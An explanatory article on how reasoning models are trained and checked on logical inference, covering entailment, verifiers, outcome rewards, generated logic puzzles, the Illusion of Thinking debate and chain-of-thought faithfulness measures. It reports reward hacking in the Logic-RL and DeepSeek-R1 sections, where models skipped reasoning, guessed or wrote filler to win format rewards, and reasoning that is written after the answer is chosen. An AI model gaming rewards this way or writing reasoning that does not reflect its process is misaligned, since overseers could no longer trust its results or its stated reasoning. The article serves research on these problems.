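# How AI reasoning systems are trained and verified on logical inference

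## What valid inference is and what it means to check it

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Logical inference, which means drawing conclusions from premises, is a natural test for these models because logicians have defined exactly when a conclusion follows. Developers need a checker, which many papers call a "verifier", both to train these models and to decide whether to trust them. This is a program or model that accepts or rejects an answer, a step or a proof. It may check whether the final answer matches an answer key, whether each step follows from its premises, or whether each step applies a permitted rule. Reasoning can pass one of these tests and fail another.

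### Valid inference and entailment

An inference is valid, meaning its premises entail its conclusion, if the conclusion is true in every situation in which the premises are true. Entailment depends only on the premises and the conclusion, not on the steps someone used to get from one to the other.

An argument can be valid even if its premises are false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives this example: if a university charges high fees, only the rich will enroll; the university charges high fees; therefore only the rich will enroll. Either premise may be false, but if both are true, the conclusion must be true. Inductive arguments give their conclusions weaker support. If every swan observed so far has been white and Smoothy is a swan, Smoothy is probably white but could still be black.

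An inference can have a true conclusion and still be invalid. In an example from University of Miami course notes, the premises are that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, and the conclusion is that Socrates has a beard. He did have one, but the premises would also be true if he were clean-shaven, so the inference is invalid.

In formal work, an "interpretation" or "structure" represents a situation. It consists of a collection of objects and a meaning for each non-logical word, such as "manager" or "Alex". Logical words like "all", "not" and "if" keep a fixed meaning. The Miami notes reinterpret "man" as motor car, "mortal" as expensive and "Socrates" as a Corvette. The inference to "Socrates is mortal" is still valid, because its validity depends only on the form of the sentences.

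*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates faulty model reasoning with an argument that infers "Alex lacks access" from "All managers have access" and "Alex is not a manager." Logicians call this mistake denying the antecedent, and one counterexample is enough to refute it. If Alex is an engineer and engineers also have access, both premises are true but the conclusion is false.

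### Testing entailment by looking for a counterexample

The refutation of the Alex inference uses a general method, which is to add the negation of the conclusion to the premises and look for a situation in which all of these sentences are true. Such a situation is a counterexample and shows that the inference is invalid. If there is none, the set of sentences is unsatisfiable, and the premises entail the conclusion.

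LibreTexts' *Semantic Notions* gives a short proof that premises entail a conclusion exactly when the premises and the negated conclusion cannot all be true together. If the premises entail the conclusion, any situation that makes the premises true also makes the conclusion true and its negation false, so the premises and the negation are never true together. Conversely, if no situation makes the premises and the negation true together, every situation that makes the premises true must also make the conclusion true, which is what entailment means.

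For the Alex inference, we only need to consider a world in which Alex is the only person, which leaves four possibilities. The negation of "Alex lacks access" is "Alex has access".

| Alex's situation | All managers have access | Alex is not a manager | Alex has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| manager, with access | true | false | true |
| manager, without access | false | false | false |
| not a manager, with access | true | true | true |
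| not a manager, without access | true | true | false |

All three sentences are true in the third row, so the set is satisfiable and the inference is invalid. By contrast, the inference from "all managers have access" and "Alex is a manager" to "Alex has access" is valid. A counterexample would have to make Alex a manager without access, which would make "all managers have access" false. Adding more people to the world doesn't change this, because that premise must still hold for Alex. The premises and the negated conclusion are therefore jointly unsatisfiable.

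Contradictory premises entail every sentence, because they are never true together and so remain unsatisfiable when the negation of any conclusion is added. A program that tests only for this unsatisfiability will therefore accept any conclusion from them. The Miami notes recommend first checking that the premises are satisfiable.

### Derivations by rules

Four rows are easy to list, but in general there can be infinitely many situations. A derivation avoids having to check them all. It is a finite series of steps, each of which applies a rule from a fixed list to the premises or to earlier conclusions. The best-known rule, modus ponens, lets us infer "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". Another, universal instantiation, lets us apply a statement about everything to one thing, so "all managers have access" gives "if Alex is a manager, Alex has access". With the further premise "Alex is a manager",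 modus ponens gives "Alex has access". Someone who knows nothing about Alex or managers can check both steps, since the rules depend only on the form of the sentences.

A system of such rules is sound if it yields only conclusions that the premises entail, and complete if it yields all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) presents a system with both properties for first-order logic, the logic of "all", "some", "and", "or", "not" and "if". Any system worth using must be sound, but some richer logics have no complete system. The encyclopedia's entry on logical consequence notes that these definitions are biased, since they treat truth in situations as the standard the rules must meet. Some philosophers instead explain validity through proof, and some doubt that anyone can justify the rules at all.

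Because first-order logic has complete proof systems, a program can eventually confirm every entailment that holds, but this may take a long time, and the program may run forever on an entailment that does not hold. Failure to find a proof within an hour is therefore weak evidence that an inference is invalid, while a single counterexample proves that it is.

### A right answer, a valid step and a permitted rule

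Suppose all managers have access, all engineers have access, and Alex is an engineer. Suppose also that each step of reasoning may apply only one rule, either universal instantiation or modus ponens. A model asked whether Alex has access could reach the correct answer, "yes", in at least three ways.

| What the model writes | Right answer | Valid steps | Permitted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| All managers have access and Alex is an engineer, so Alex has access. | yes | no | no |
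| All engineers have access and Alex is an engineer, so Alex has access. | yes | yes | no |
| All engineers have access, so if Alex is an engineer, Alex has access. Alex is an engineer, so Alex has access. | yes | yes | yes |

A checker that looks only at answers accepts all three. The reasoning in the top row fails because the premises it cites do not entail its conclusion. In a building where only managers have access, both premises could be true and Alex could still lack access. The reasoning in the middle row is valid but combines two rules in one step. That step lacks rule conformity, which means correctly applying a rule from a stated list.

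Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, ask models for complete proofs because models sometimes reach right answers through spurious inferences. A proof can also fail solely because a step cites the wrong rule. For example, a step might get C from "A and C" by citing a rule that extracts the left half of an "and" sentence. C does follow, but by a different rule.

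In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) called a step "strictly valid" if it could be proved with just the rules in their reference proofs, and "broadly valid" if it could be proved only in a more powerful system. Which rules a grader accepts can matter a good deal. Zhang and colleagues trained models with one set of rules and then tested them on FOLIO, a collection of logic problems built with the help of human annotators. Some of those problems have valid derivations that need further rules for "all" and "some". A grader that accepted only the training rules would mark down these derivations even though they are valid.

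If the listed rules are sound, every step that conforms to them is valid. That guarantee fails if any rule is unsound. For example, if the list included denying the antecedent, the faulty inference about Alex would conform to the rules.

Valid steps can also lead to a wrong answer, most easily through a mistake in formalization, the translation of ordinary language into a formal language that a machine can check. Suppose the building's actual policy is that *only* managers have access. "Alex is not a manager, so Alex lacks access" is then a valid inference. But if someone formalizes the policy as "all managers have access," even a flawless checker will reject the inference as invalid.

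### How models learn to write out steps

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and the software picks one. A reasoning model produces its chain of thought, the text it writes before its final answer, in the same way. Nothing in this procedure enforces a rule of logic. The model can write "So Alex lacks access" because similar wording often follows similar premises, and training changes how probable such continuations are.

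The main training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check supplies the reward. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as a repeated cycle of sampling several answers to each of many questions and adjusting the model toward the correct ones. In Lambert's example, the model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. It writes out its additions and puts the result in a box, and a short program extracts the boxed number and compares it with the correct answer, 77. A match earns a reward of 1, regardless of how the model arrived at it.

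This is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer, whereas a process reward depends on the intermediate steps. An outcome reward is easy to compute because it needs only an answer key or a test, but it cannot distinguish the top and bottom rows of the table above. A process reward can, provided that something such as Zhang and colleagues' logic solver can check the steps reliably.

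Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on outcomes. They instructed the model to put its reasoning and its answer between separate markers, then rewarded right answers and correct formatting without constraining the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. They did not use trained reward models to score answers or steps in reasoning tasks, because they had seen such models lead to reward hacking, in which the model being trained raises the measured reward without doing the intended task.

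They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with others to the same question. For a group of responses with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, response i receives the "advantage"

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where m is the mean of the group's rewards and s is their standard deviation. The update makes the tokens of a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, within limits that keep the model from changing too much at once.

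Take four sampled answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. For the standard deviation, *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives the formula that divides by the size of the group, so

s = √[(0.75² + 0.25² + 0.25² + 0.25²) / 4] = √0.1875 ≈ 0.433

The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The four advantages sum to zero. If all four answers had been right, or all four wrong, every rᵢ − m would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group. Guo and colleagues drew 16 answers to each question, but the calculation is the same.

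With an outcome reward, the +1.73 applies to the whole winning response. If that response contains an invalid step that happened not to make the answer wrong, training makes that step more probable. Training also makes valid steps less probable when they appear in a losing response, for example before a mistake at the end. Over many questions, valid reasoning should become more probable overall, because it reaches right answers more often. How far this happens is an empirical question, and it depends on how easily a model can get the same reward without valid reasoning.

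### False positives and false negatives

A checker produces a false positive when it accepts a wrong answer, step or proof, and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that these labels depend on what the reward is for. If a checker accepts a right answer with a flawed step, that is a true positive when the aim is right answers but a false positive when the aim is valid reasoning.

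Checkers can err by rejecting correct answers or by accepting wrong ones. Programs that compare mathematical answers by fixed rules err mostly by rejecting correct answers. For example, one may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different. On the MATH-500 benchmark, one such program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, according to figures collected by Gupta and Joshi. A language model in the same role rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

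Random errors in a checker are easier to tolerate than systematic ones. Suppose a checker randomly accepts a fraction f of wrong answers and rejects a fraction n of right ones. A right answer then earns an average reward of 1 − n and a wrong one earns f, so the difference that drives learning shrinks from 1 to 1 − f − n. As long as that difference stays above zero, the model should still learn, but more slowly. In one experiment in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% were flipped.

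Errors with a pattern can do far more damage than random ones, because a model can learn the pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports controlled experiments on arithmetic in which systematic false negatives acted much like random noise, while systematic false positives could stall learning or destroy performance. When the checker wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) stresses that false positives in ordinary test suites for code are also systematic, because the same wrong program passes every time and the error never averages out. Such errors don't always ruin performance. Gupta and Joshi list a case in which leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. A checker's error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to its effect on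 training.

### Correct by what standard?

Every method of training or checking a reasoning model relies on a standard of correctness that someone supplied. An outcome reward depends on an answer key, whose writer can be wrong. A test of validity depends on an account of truth in situations and on whoever formalized the problem, who must, for example, distinguish "all managers" from "only managers". A check of rule conformity depends on whoever wrote the list of rules. The choice of logic is also open to dispute. Classical mathematics uses the law of the excluded middle, that every statement is either true or false, to justify some steps that are not allowed in intuitionistic mathematics, which requires a construction for each claim of existence.

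## Training on generated logic problems of increasing depth

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs many problems with reliable answer keys. A program can supply them by building each logic problem around a known solution. It can also make the problems harder, for instance by putting more inferences between the premises and the conclusion. A problem's depth is the number of inferences on the longest path through its proof. Researchers disagree about whether training can keep raising the depth that reasoning models can handle, or whether the models have a limit that training cannot remove.

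### Knights, knaves and satisfiability

*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on fewer than 5,000 generated puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave. Both halves of his statement would then be false, which would make the whole statement true, but a knave cannot say anything true. So Zoey is a knave, which means her statement is false and Oliver is a knight.

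The model earned 2 points for a fully correct answer, lost 1.5 for a wrong one, and lost 2 for a missing or unreadable one. It also gained or lost a point depending on whether its response had the required format, with a reasoning part and an answer part. Early versions of the format rule led to reward hacking, in which the model skipped the reasoning, guessed repeatedly, or filled the space with phrases like "thinking process here". Xie and colleagues tightened the rule each time they found such a trick. A format rule can make a model write something before its answer but can't test whether that text supports the answer.

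The training puzzles had three to seven characters. Average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight characters rose from 19% to 89%. On eight-character puzzles, a size not used in training, it rose from 1% to 67%. Guessing cannot explain this result, since eight characters allow 256 combinations. The model also improved by 125% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and by 38% on those from an easier competition, the AMC. These are relative gains, so a rise from 4% to 9% would count as 125%.

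Later projects used other kinds of puzzle. SynLogic (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of many generated reasoning tasks. *SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a formula true. For example, "(x₁ or not x₂) and (x₂ or x₃)" is true when x₁ and x₃ are true and x₂ is false. *SATQuest* turns such formulas into questions and checks the answers with a solver. It can present the same formula in mathematical notation, in a machine-readable format or as a story.

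Training on these questions improved the models' results, and the improvement carried over to larger formulas, but the models still had difficulty moving between formats. A formula entails the same things in any format, so a model that does well in one format and badly in another has learned something narrower than the logic the two formats share.

### How ScaleLogic builds a problem

The number of characters or variables controls a puzzle's depth only loosely, because a large puzzle can have a short solution. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ScaleLogic, a generator that sets the depth directly and has a separate setting for which logical words the problems use. Each problem gives a list of facts and rules and, by default, four candidate conclusions. The model has to pick the only conclusion that follows from the list.

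The generator works backwards from the candidates. In a small instance with two candidates and a depth of 2, it starts with the candidate "Alice is torle" and creates the rule "If Alice is brask, then Alice is torle." To support "Alice is brask", it adds the rule "If Alice is fimet and Alice is lodun, then Alice is brask." That reaches depth 2, so it lists "Alice is fimet" and "Alice is lodun" as facts. It builds a second proof tree the same way for the other candidate, "Alice is quave", then breaks that tree by deleting one of its facts or rules at random.

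| | Intact tree | Broken tree |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Alice is fimet. Alice is lodun. | Alice is mardo. (Deleted: Alice is pelix.) |
| First rule | If Alice is fimet and lodun, then Alice is brask. | If Alice is mardo and pelix, then Alice is zerin. |
| Second rule | If Alice is brask, then Alice is torle. | If Alice is zerin, then Alice is quave. |
| Candidate | Alice is torle. | Alice is quave. |

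The model receives the seven remaining sentences in random order. "Alice is torle" follows from them in two inferences. "Alice is quave" does not follow. If Alice is fimet, lodun, brask, torle and mardo, but not pelix, zerin or quave, all seven sentences are true and "Alice is quave" is false.

If the problems include the word "not", the generator can also break a tree by flipping part of a fact or rule, for example by changing "Alice is pelix" to "Alice is not pelix". One change is enough because each inference uses new predicates, so no other route leads to the same candidate. The nonsense words keep the model from relying on world knowledge. The generator also adds up to five distracting rules that cannot complete a proof. Wang and colleagues checked the answer keys for 1,000 problems from each configuration with Z3, a program that tests whether logical formulas can all be true together,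 and found every key correct.

### Five logics and the cost of depth

The simplest of ScaleLogic's five logics has only "if–then" rules with one condition each, so solving a problem means finding a path through a graph. The second adds "and", so a rule can have two conditions, and the model must establish both. The third adds "not".

The fourth logic adds "or" to the conclusions of rules. The rule "if Alice is a pet, then Alice is a cat or a dog" and the fact "Alice is a pet" do not imply that Alice is a cat. The model must either rule out that Alice is a dog or show that both possibilities lead to the same conclusion. The fifth logic adds "for all", as in "anyone who is a cat is a mammal", and one proof may apply such a rule to both Alice and Bob. None of the five logics requires proof by contradiction.

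The only reward is for a final answer that matches the answer key. Wang and colleagues trained mainly with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and sampled eight responses to each problem. Their main model was the version of Qwen3-4B that answers without a separate thinking phase. They repeated the main experiment on Qwen3-8B and part of it on Ministral3-3B, a model from a different family.

They measured effort as T, the number of training steps a model needed to answer 90% of held-out problems correctly, and trained a separate model for each depth D. In every logic, the results closely fit a power law:

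T = a · D^γ

The constant a and the exponent γ depend on the logic. Doubling the depth multiplies the effort by 2^γ.

| Logic | Greatest training depth | Exponent γ | Effort when depth doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| "if–then" only | 96 | 1.05 | × 2.1 |
| adding "and" | 28 | 1.67 | × 3.2 |
| adding "not" | 28 | 1.77 | × 3.4 |
| adding "or" | 20 | 2.11 | × 4.3 |
| adding "for all" | 14 | 2.60 | × 6.1 |

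In the richest logic, training took 98 steps for depth 8 and 414 for depth 14. The law predicts a ratio of (14/8)^2.60, or about 4.3, and the actual ratio is 4.2. On Qwen3-8B, the exponents ranged from 0.99 to 2.53 in the same order.

Problems in richer logics are longer and wordier, but the extra words are not what makes training slower. When Wang and colleagues padded the simplest problems with empty phrases such as "and True" and "or False", the exponent hardly changed (0.98, against 1.06 without the padding over the same depths). Counting steps, however, understates how much more computation deeper problems require, because their prompts and responses are longer. When training is measured in arithmetic operations, the exponents range from 1.44 to 3.12.

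The exponent also depends on the mix of training problems. In the logic with "and", it was 1.70 when the problems were spread evenly over all depths up to the target, and 2.36 when every problem was at the target depth. It fell to 1.33 with a curriculum that started with shallow problems and added deeper ones whenever recent accuracy reached 70%. In the richest logic, a curriculum lowered the exponent from 2.60 to 2.30.

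One likely reason is that training on deep problems alone rewards many lucky guesses, since a model that cannot yet solve them still picks the right candidate a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that shallow problems make it easier for the model to start learning useful patterns of reasoning. With a curriculum, long chains of thought appeared at about the same stage of training whatever the target depth, but without one they appeared later for deeper targets.

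### Gains on mathematics and science

Training on these nonsense problems also improved results on ordinary ones. Qwen3-4B's average on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science, rose from 49.39% to 60.05% after training at depth 14 in the richest logic. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 21.67% to 43.75%, but on Minerva, another set of quantitative problems, it rose only from 40.21% to 43.70%.

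Training on the two simplest logics brought the average to only about 52%, no matter how long it continued. After about 100 steps each, the gain was 2.32 points with the simplest logic and 6.33 with the richest.

To find out what caused the gains, Wang and colleagues trained the same model on the same depth-8 problems in other ways. They rewarded one version only for format, rewarded another at random, and trained a third to imitate correct proofs.

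| Training | New ScaleLogic problems | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 34.35% | 49.39% |
| reward for right answers | 90.30% | 55.72% |
| reward for format only | 37.43% | 49.36% |
| random reward | 32.17% | 48.06% |
| imitation of correct proofs | 97.30% | 24.08% |

The model trained by imitation did best on logic, but its average on the other benchmarks fell by half. Rewards unrelated to correctness produced almost no improvement. The gain therefore depends on rewarding right answers, and neither exposure to the problems nor reinforcement learning by itself can explain it.

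It is less clear that the gain comes from learning logic. Over the same training, the average response grew from about 1,700 tokens to 5,600 with the reward for right answers, but shrank with the other two rewards. Since the model started without a thinking phase, part of the improvement may come from writing longer responses.

One example fits either explanation. The problem is to count the integers k from −500 to 500 for which log(kx) = 2 log(x + 2) has exactly one real solution. The equation reduces to a quadratic. In the response Wang and colleagues print, the untrained model counts only the values of k for which the quadratic has a single root, and answers 2. The trained model also counts the values for which the quadratic has two roots but only one lies where the logarithms are defined. It therefore includes every negative k and gets the correct answer, 501. The trained model solved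 the problem in seven of eight attempts, and the untrained model in none.

Training the same model with the same method on satisfiability problems from a generator called SATURN also raised its benchmark average, to 54.15%. Larger formulas then brought no further gain.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A year earlier, researchers at Apple had argued that reasoning models break down beyond a certain level of complexity. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles of adjustable size:

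- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping:** swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.
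- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

These puzzles test planning rather than entailment, but they are difficult in a similar way because one illegal move invalidates a solution. A simulator checked every move.

Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then dropped to almost zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed at about eight disks. In River Crossing it failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. As puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below the length limit. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, performance did not improve. They found this striking because following an algorithm should be easier than discovering one.

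*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, raised two main objections, the first about output limits. At about 10 tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for solutions with at most 12 or 13 disks. Most models failed before nine disks, so the limit cannot explain the collapse. Lawsen acknowledged this and argued that the models chose to stop early, quoting one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

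In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues answered that the first wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle typically came at around move 40 of 255, so the models' lists contained errors and were not merely cut short. The team also ran DeepSeek-R1 without random sampling to test whether unlucky token choices caused the failures in long outputs, and its accuracy still collapsed.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. They did so with very high accuracy, though in only a few trials. The models had probably seen this textbook algorithm in training, so the result shows that they know the method but not that they can carry out thousands of moves without an error, which is what the original test measured.

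The second objection was that some puzzles had no solution. River Crossing is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the test counted every attempt at these puzzles as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases in their revision, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. They kept their conclusion, since most models already failed at three pairs.

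In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) ran a replication with Gemini 2.5 Pro that supported one side on Tower of Hanoi and the other on River Crossing. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time so that output length could not matter, and the model still failed at around eight disks. For River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles, and the model reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three.

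A puzzle's size is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty. With a boat that holds four people, two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, so no actor is separated from their agent. The solution for 100 pairs is long but just repeats this pattern. With five pairs and a boat that holds three people, very few sequences of crossings are safe.

### Sudden collapse or accumulated errors

Newer models show the same pattern. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine puzzles such as Sudoku, graph coloring and the Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but fell abruptly, often by more than 50%, past a threshold that depended on the task. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any of the six.

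Utsho and colleagues assume that genuine reasoning would degrade gradually, so an abrupt fall points to shallow pattern matching. Their own arithmetic undermines this assumption. They note that a model that makes each move correctly with probability p completes a solution of L moves with probability about p^L, which is 0.999^L if p is 0.999 for every move.

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of no error |
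|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Adding four disks cuts this imaginary model's success rate from 77% to 2%, even though it is equally reliable at every move. The drop looks sudden because each added disk doubles the number of moves.

A constant error rate does not fit all the evidence. If the rate were constant, the first mistake would come after about the same number of moves in any long puzzle, but Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks and fewer than 50 with 12.

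Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that independent errors fit the data poorly. In their account, small inaccuracies in the attention mechanism, through which a model draws on earlier text, add up over a long task. The model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Accuracy then depends on the length of the task, c, and on just two other numbers: a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which an error can plausibly go. When q is 2, their formula reduces to

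accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²))

With r = 0.0001, for instance, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on eight repetitive tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. The formula matched most of the results well but failed completely in one case. They offer it as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses.

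A list of moves alone does not show whether a model chose a wrong move or chose well but lost track of where the disks were. *LEAD* (2026) separates these two mistakes by supplying the best strategy and asking the model to write out the position after every move.

A model that follows the right method but makes occasional slips can thus also lose accuracy on long problems. For someone who needs a correct derivation of 1,000 steps, a wrong one is equally useless whether the model slipped or had no method. The remedy depends on the cause, since training or better checking might reduce slips, while a model without a method would need to learn one.

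### How far the power law reaches

In the ScaleLogic experiments, training worked at every depth Wang and colleagues tested, and they conclude that failures on long problems are "not fundamental to the underlying architecture". Their evidence is strongest for the simplest logic, which they tested to depth 96, compared with depth 14 for the richest.

The power law fit better than an exponential curve in all five logics, but the two can look alike over so short a range, and their forecasts differ widely. For depth 28 in the richest logic, the power law predicts about 2,500 training steps, while the exponential curve fitted to the same data predicts about 35,000. Wang and colleagues describe the law as a summary of the depths they tested, not a reliable guide to greater ones.

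Training also increases the depth of problem that models can solve, but a limit remains. In the richest logic, models handled problems somewhat deeper than those they had trained on, but fell to chance at about three times the training depth. At depth 28, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 40%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Six larger models that had no ScaleLogic training also got worse as the problems got deeper. GPT-4o was close to guessing by depth 8. The four reasoning models, among them GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi-K2.5, did better but declined markedly beyond depth 12. Only Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, with about 100 times as many parameters as the trained model, matched it at depth 28. The comparison is rough because each of the larger models attempted only 30 problems per depth.

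Because the reward depends only on the final answer, the power law describes how much training a model needs to learn to pick the right candidate, which may differ from how much it needs to learn to write valid proofs. With four candidates, a model that solves 87% of the problems and guesses the rest reaches the 90% mark. The prompt also specifies that exactly one candidate follows, so a model can succeed by ruling out the other three without proving the right one.

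Wang and colleagues checked the reasoning in 1,768 correct responses from a model trained at depth 8 in the richest logic. A program extracted every plain assertion, such as "Alice is brask", and a theorem prover tested whether the problem's facts and rules entailed it. They entailed 94.6% of the assertions. That share is high for a model that received no reward for its steps, such as the solver-based process rewards discussed later. But with about 50 assertions per response, the average correct response still contained two or three unsupported ones.

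The test is also more lenient than a check of each inference, because an assertion passes if it follows from the problem as a whole, even if the model reached it by an invalid step. A stricter test checked whether the final answer followed from the assertions before it, and 89.4% of the responses passed. Some of those that failed may have used sound elimination or skipped obvious steps. Even in a response that passes, the model may have chosen its answer before it wrote the proof.

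## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A model could guess an answer and then write a valid proof of it. Anyone who checked the proof could still confirm that the answer follows. But the proof would not show how the model reached the answer, because the model would have given the same answer after a different proof or none. Someone who trusted the model because of its proofs would be relying on its guesses, which could be wrong on the next problem.

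Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately reflects why the model produced its answer. A valid proof is unfaithful if the model wrote it to fit a guess. If a model writes down a fallacy and its answer depends on that fallacy, the chain of thought is faithful but invalid.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reinforcement learning with an outcome reward makes models rely on their written reasoning. The researchers trained small models on 40 tasks and measured two properties of the reasoning before and after training.

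### Causal importance and sufficiency

The first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), tests whether cutting the text short changes the answer. The model first writes its whole chain of thought and an answer. Yu and colleagues then keep only the first token of the chain, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability it gives to its original answer. They repeat this with the first two tokens, the first three, and so on to the end. The score is the average distance between these probabilities and the final one:

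CIR = (1/T) · [JS(p₁, p_T) + JS(p₂, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)]

T is the number of tokens in the chain, and pₖ is the probability of the original answer after the first k tokens. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Each distribution here has just two outcomes, the original answer and anything else, so the divergence is

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

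where H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of a two-way outcome. With logarithms to base 2, JS is 0 for identical distributions and can be at most 1.

In this hypothetical example, two models write the same valid proof for a question with four candidate conclusions. The probabilities in this table are invented, and the proof is cut at only four points.

| Part of the proof kept | Model A: probability of its answer | Model A: divergence | Model B: probability of its answer | Model B: divergence |
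|---|---|---|---|---|
| first quarter | 0.25 | 0.422 | 0.90 | 0.007 |
| first half | 0.25 | 0.422 | 0.93 | 0.001 |
| first three quarters | 0.60 | 0.141 | 0.95 | 0 |
| all | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| **average (CIR)** | | **0.246** | | **0.002** |

For the first entry, the midpoint of 0.25 and 0.95 is 0.60, so the divergence is H(0.60) − (H(0.25) + H(0.95))/2 = 0.971 − 0.549 = 0.422. Model A is at chance until halfway through the proof. Model B assigns its answer a high probability from the beginning, and most of the proof doesn't change that. A checker that looked only at the proofs could not tell the two models apart.

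A score can also be low because the model reaches its answer early. If it works out the answer in the first 50 tokens and spends the next 950 checking it, most of the cuts come after the answer and the average is close to zero, even though the first 50 tokens were essential.

The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether another model can recover the answer from the text alone. Yu and colleagues delete any exact copy of the answer from the chain and give the rest to GPT-4o-mini twice, once with the question and once without it. The chain scores 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. On a question about Alex's access, "All engineers have access, and Alex is an engineer" would probably score 1, while "I will apply each rule to the facts and see what follows" would probably score 0 because it contains no facts about Alex.

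Yu and colleagues call this a permissive test, since a chain can pass with steps missing. The two answers only have to match, so both could be wrong. A low score is more informative because it means the text is too vague for a reader to work out the answer. Neither measure tests validity, because an invalid step can change a model's answer and can also lead a second model to the same mistake.

### Training on 40 tasks

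The tasks came from ReasoningGym, a collection of more than 100 kinds of generated problem, each with a program that scores the answers. They include geometry, small Sudoku grids and matrix operations. The main model was Qwen2.5-3B, which had been trained to follow instructions but not with this kind of reinforcement learning.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Tasks that started with low scores rarely improved, and starting and final scores were moderately correlated (rank correlation of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency).

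Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On the other tasks, accuracy often improved while the reasoning became less informative. In advanced geometry, the trained model wrote out slopes, line equations and the point where the lines meet. On a task that asks for a series of changes to a matrix, it began to write general plans or partly restate the instructions, without showing the intermediate matrices, but still got more answers right than before.

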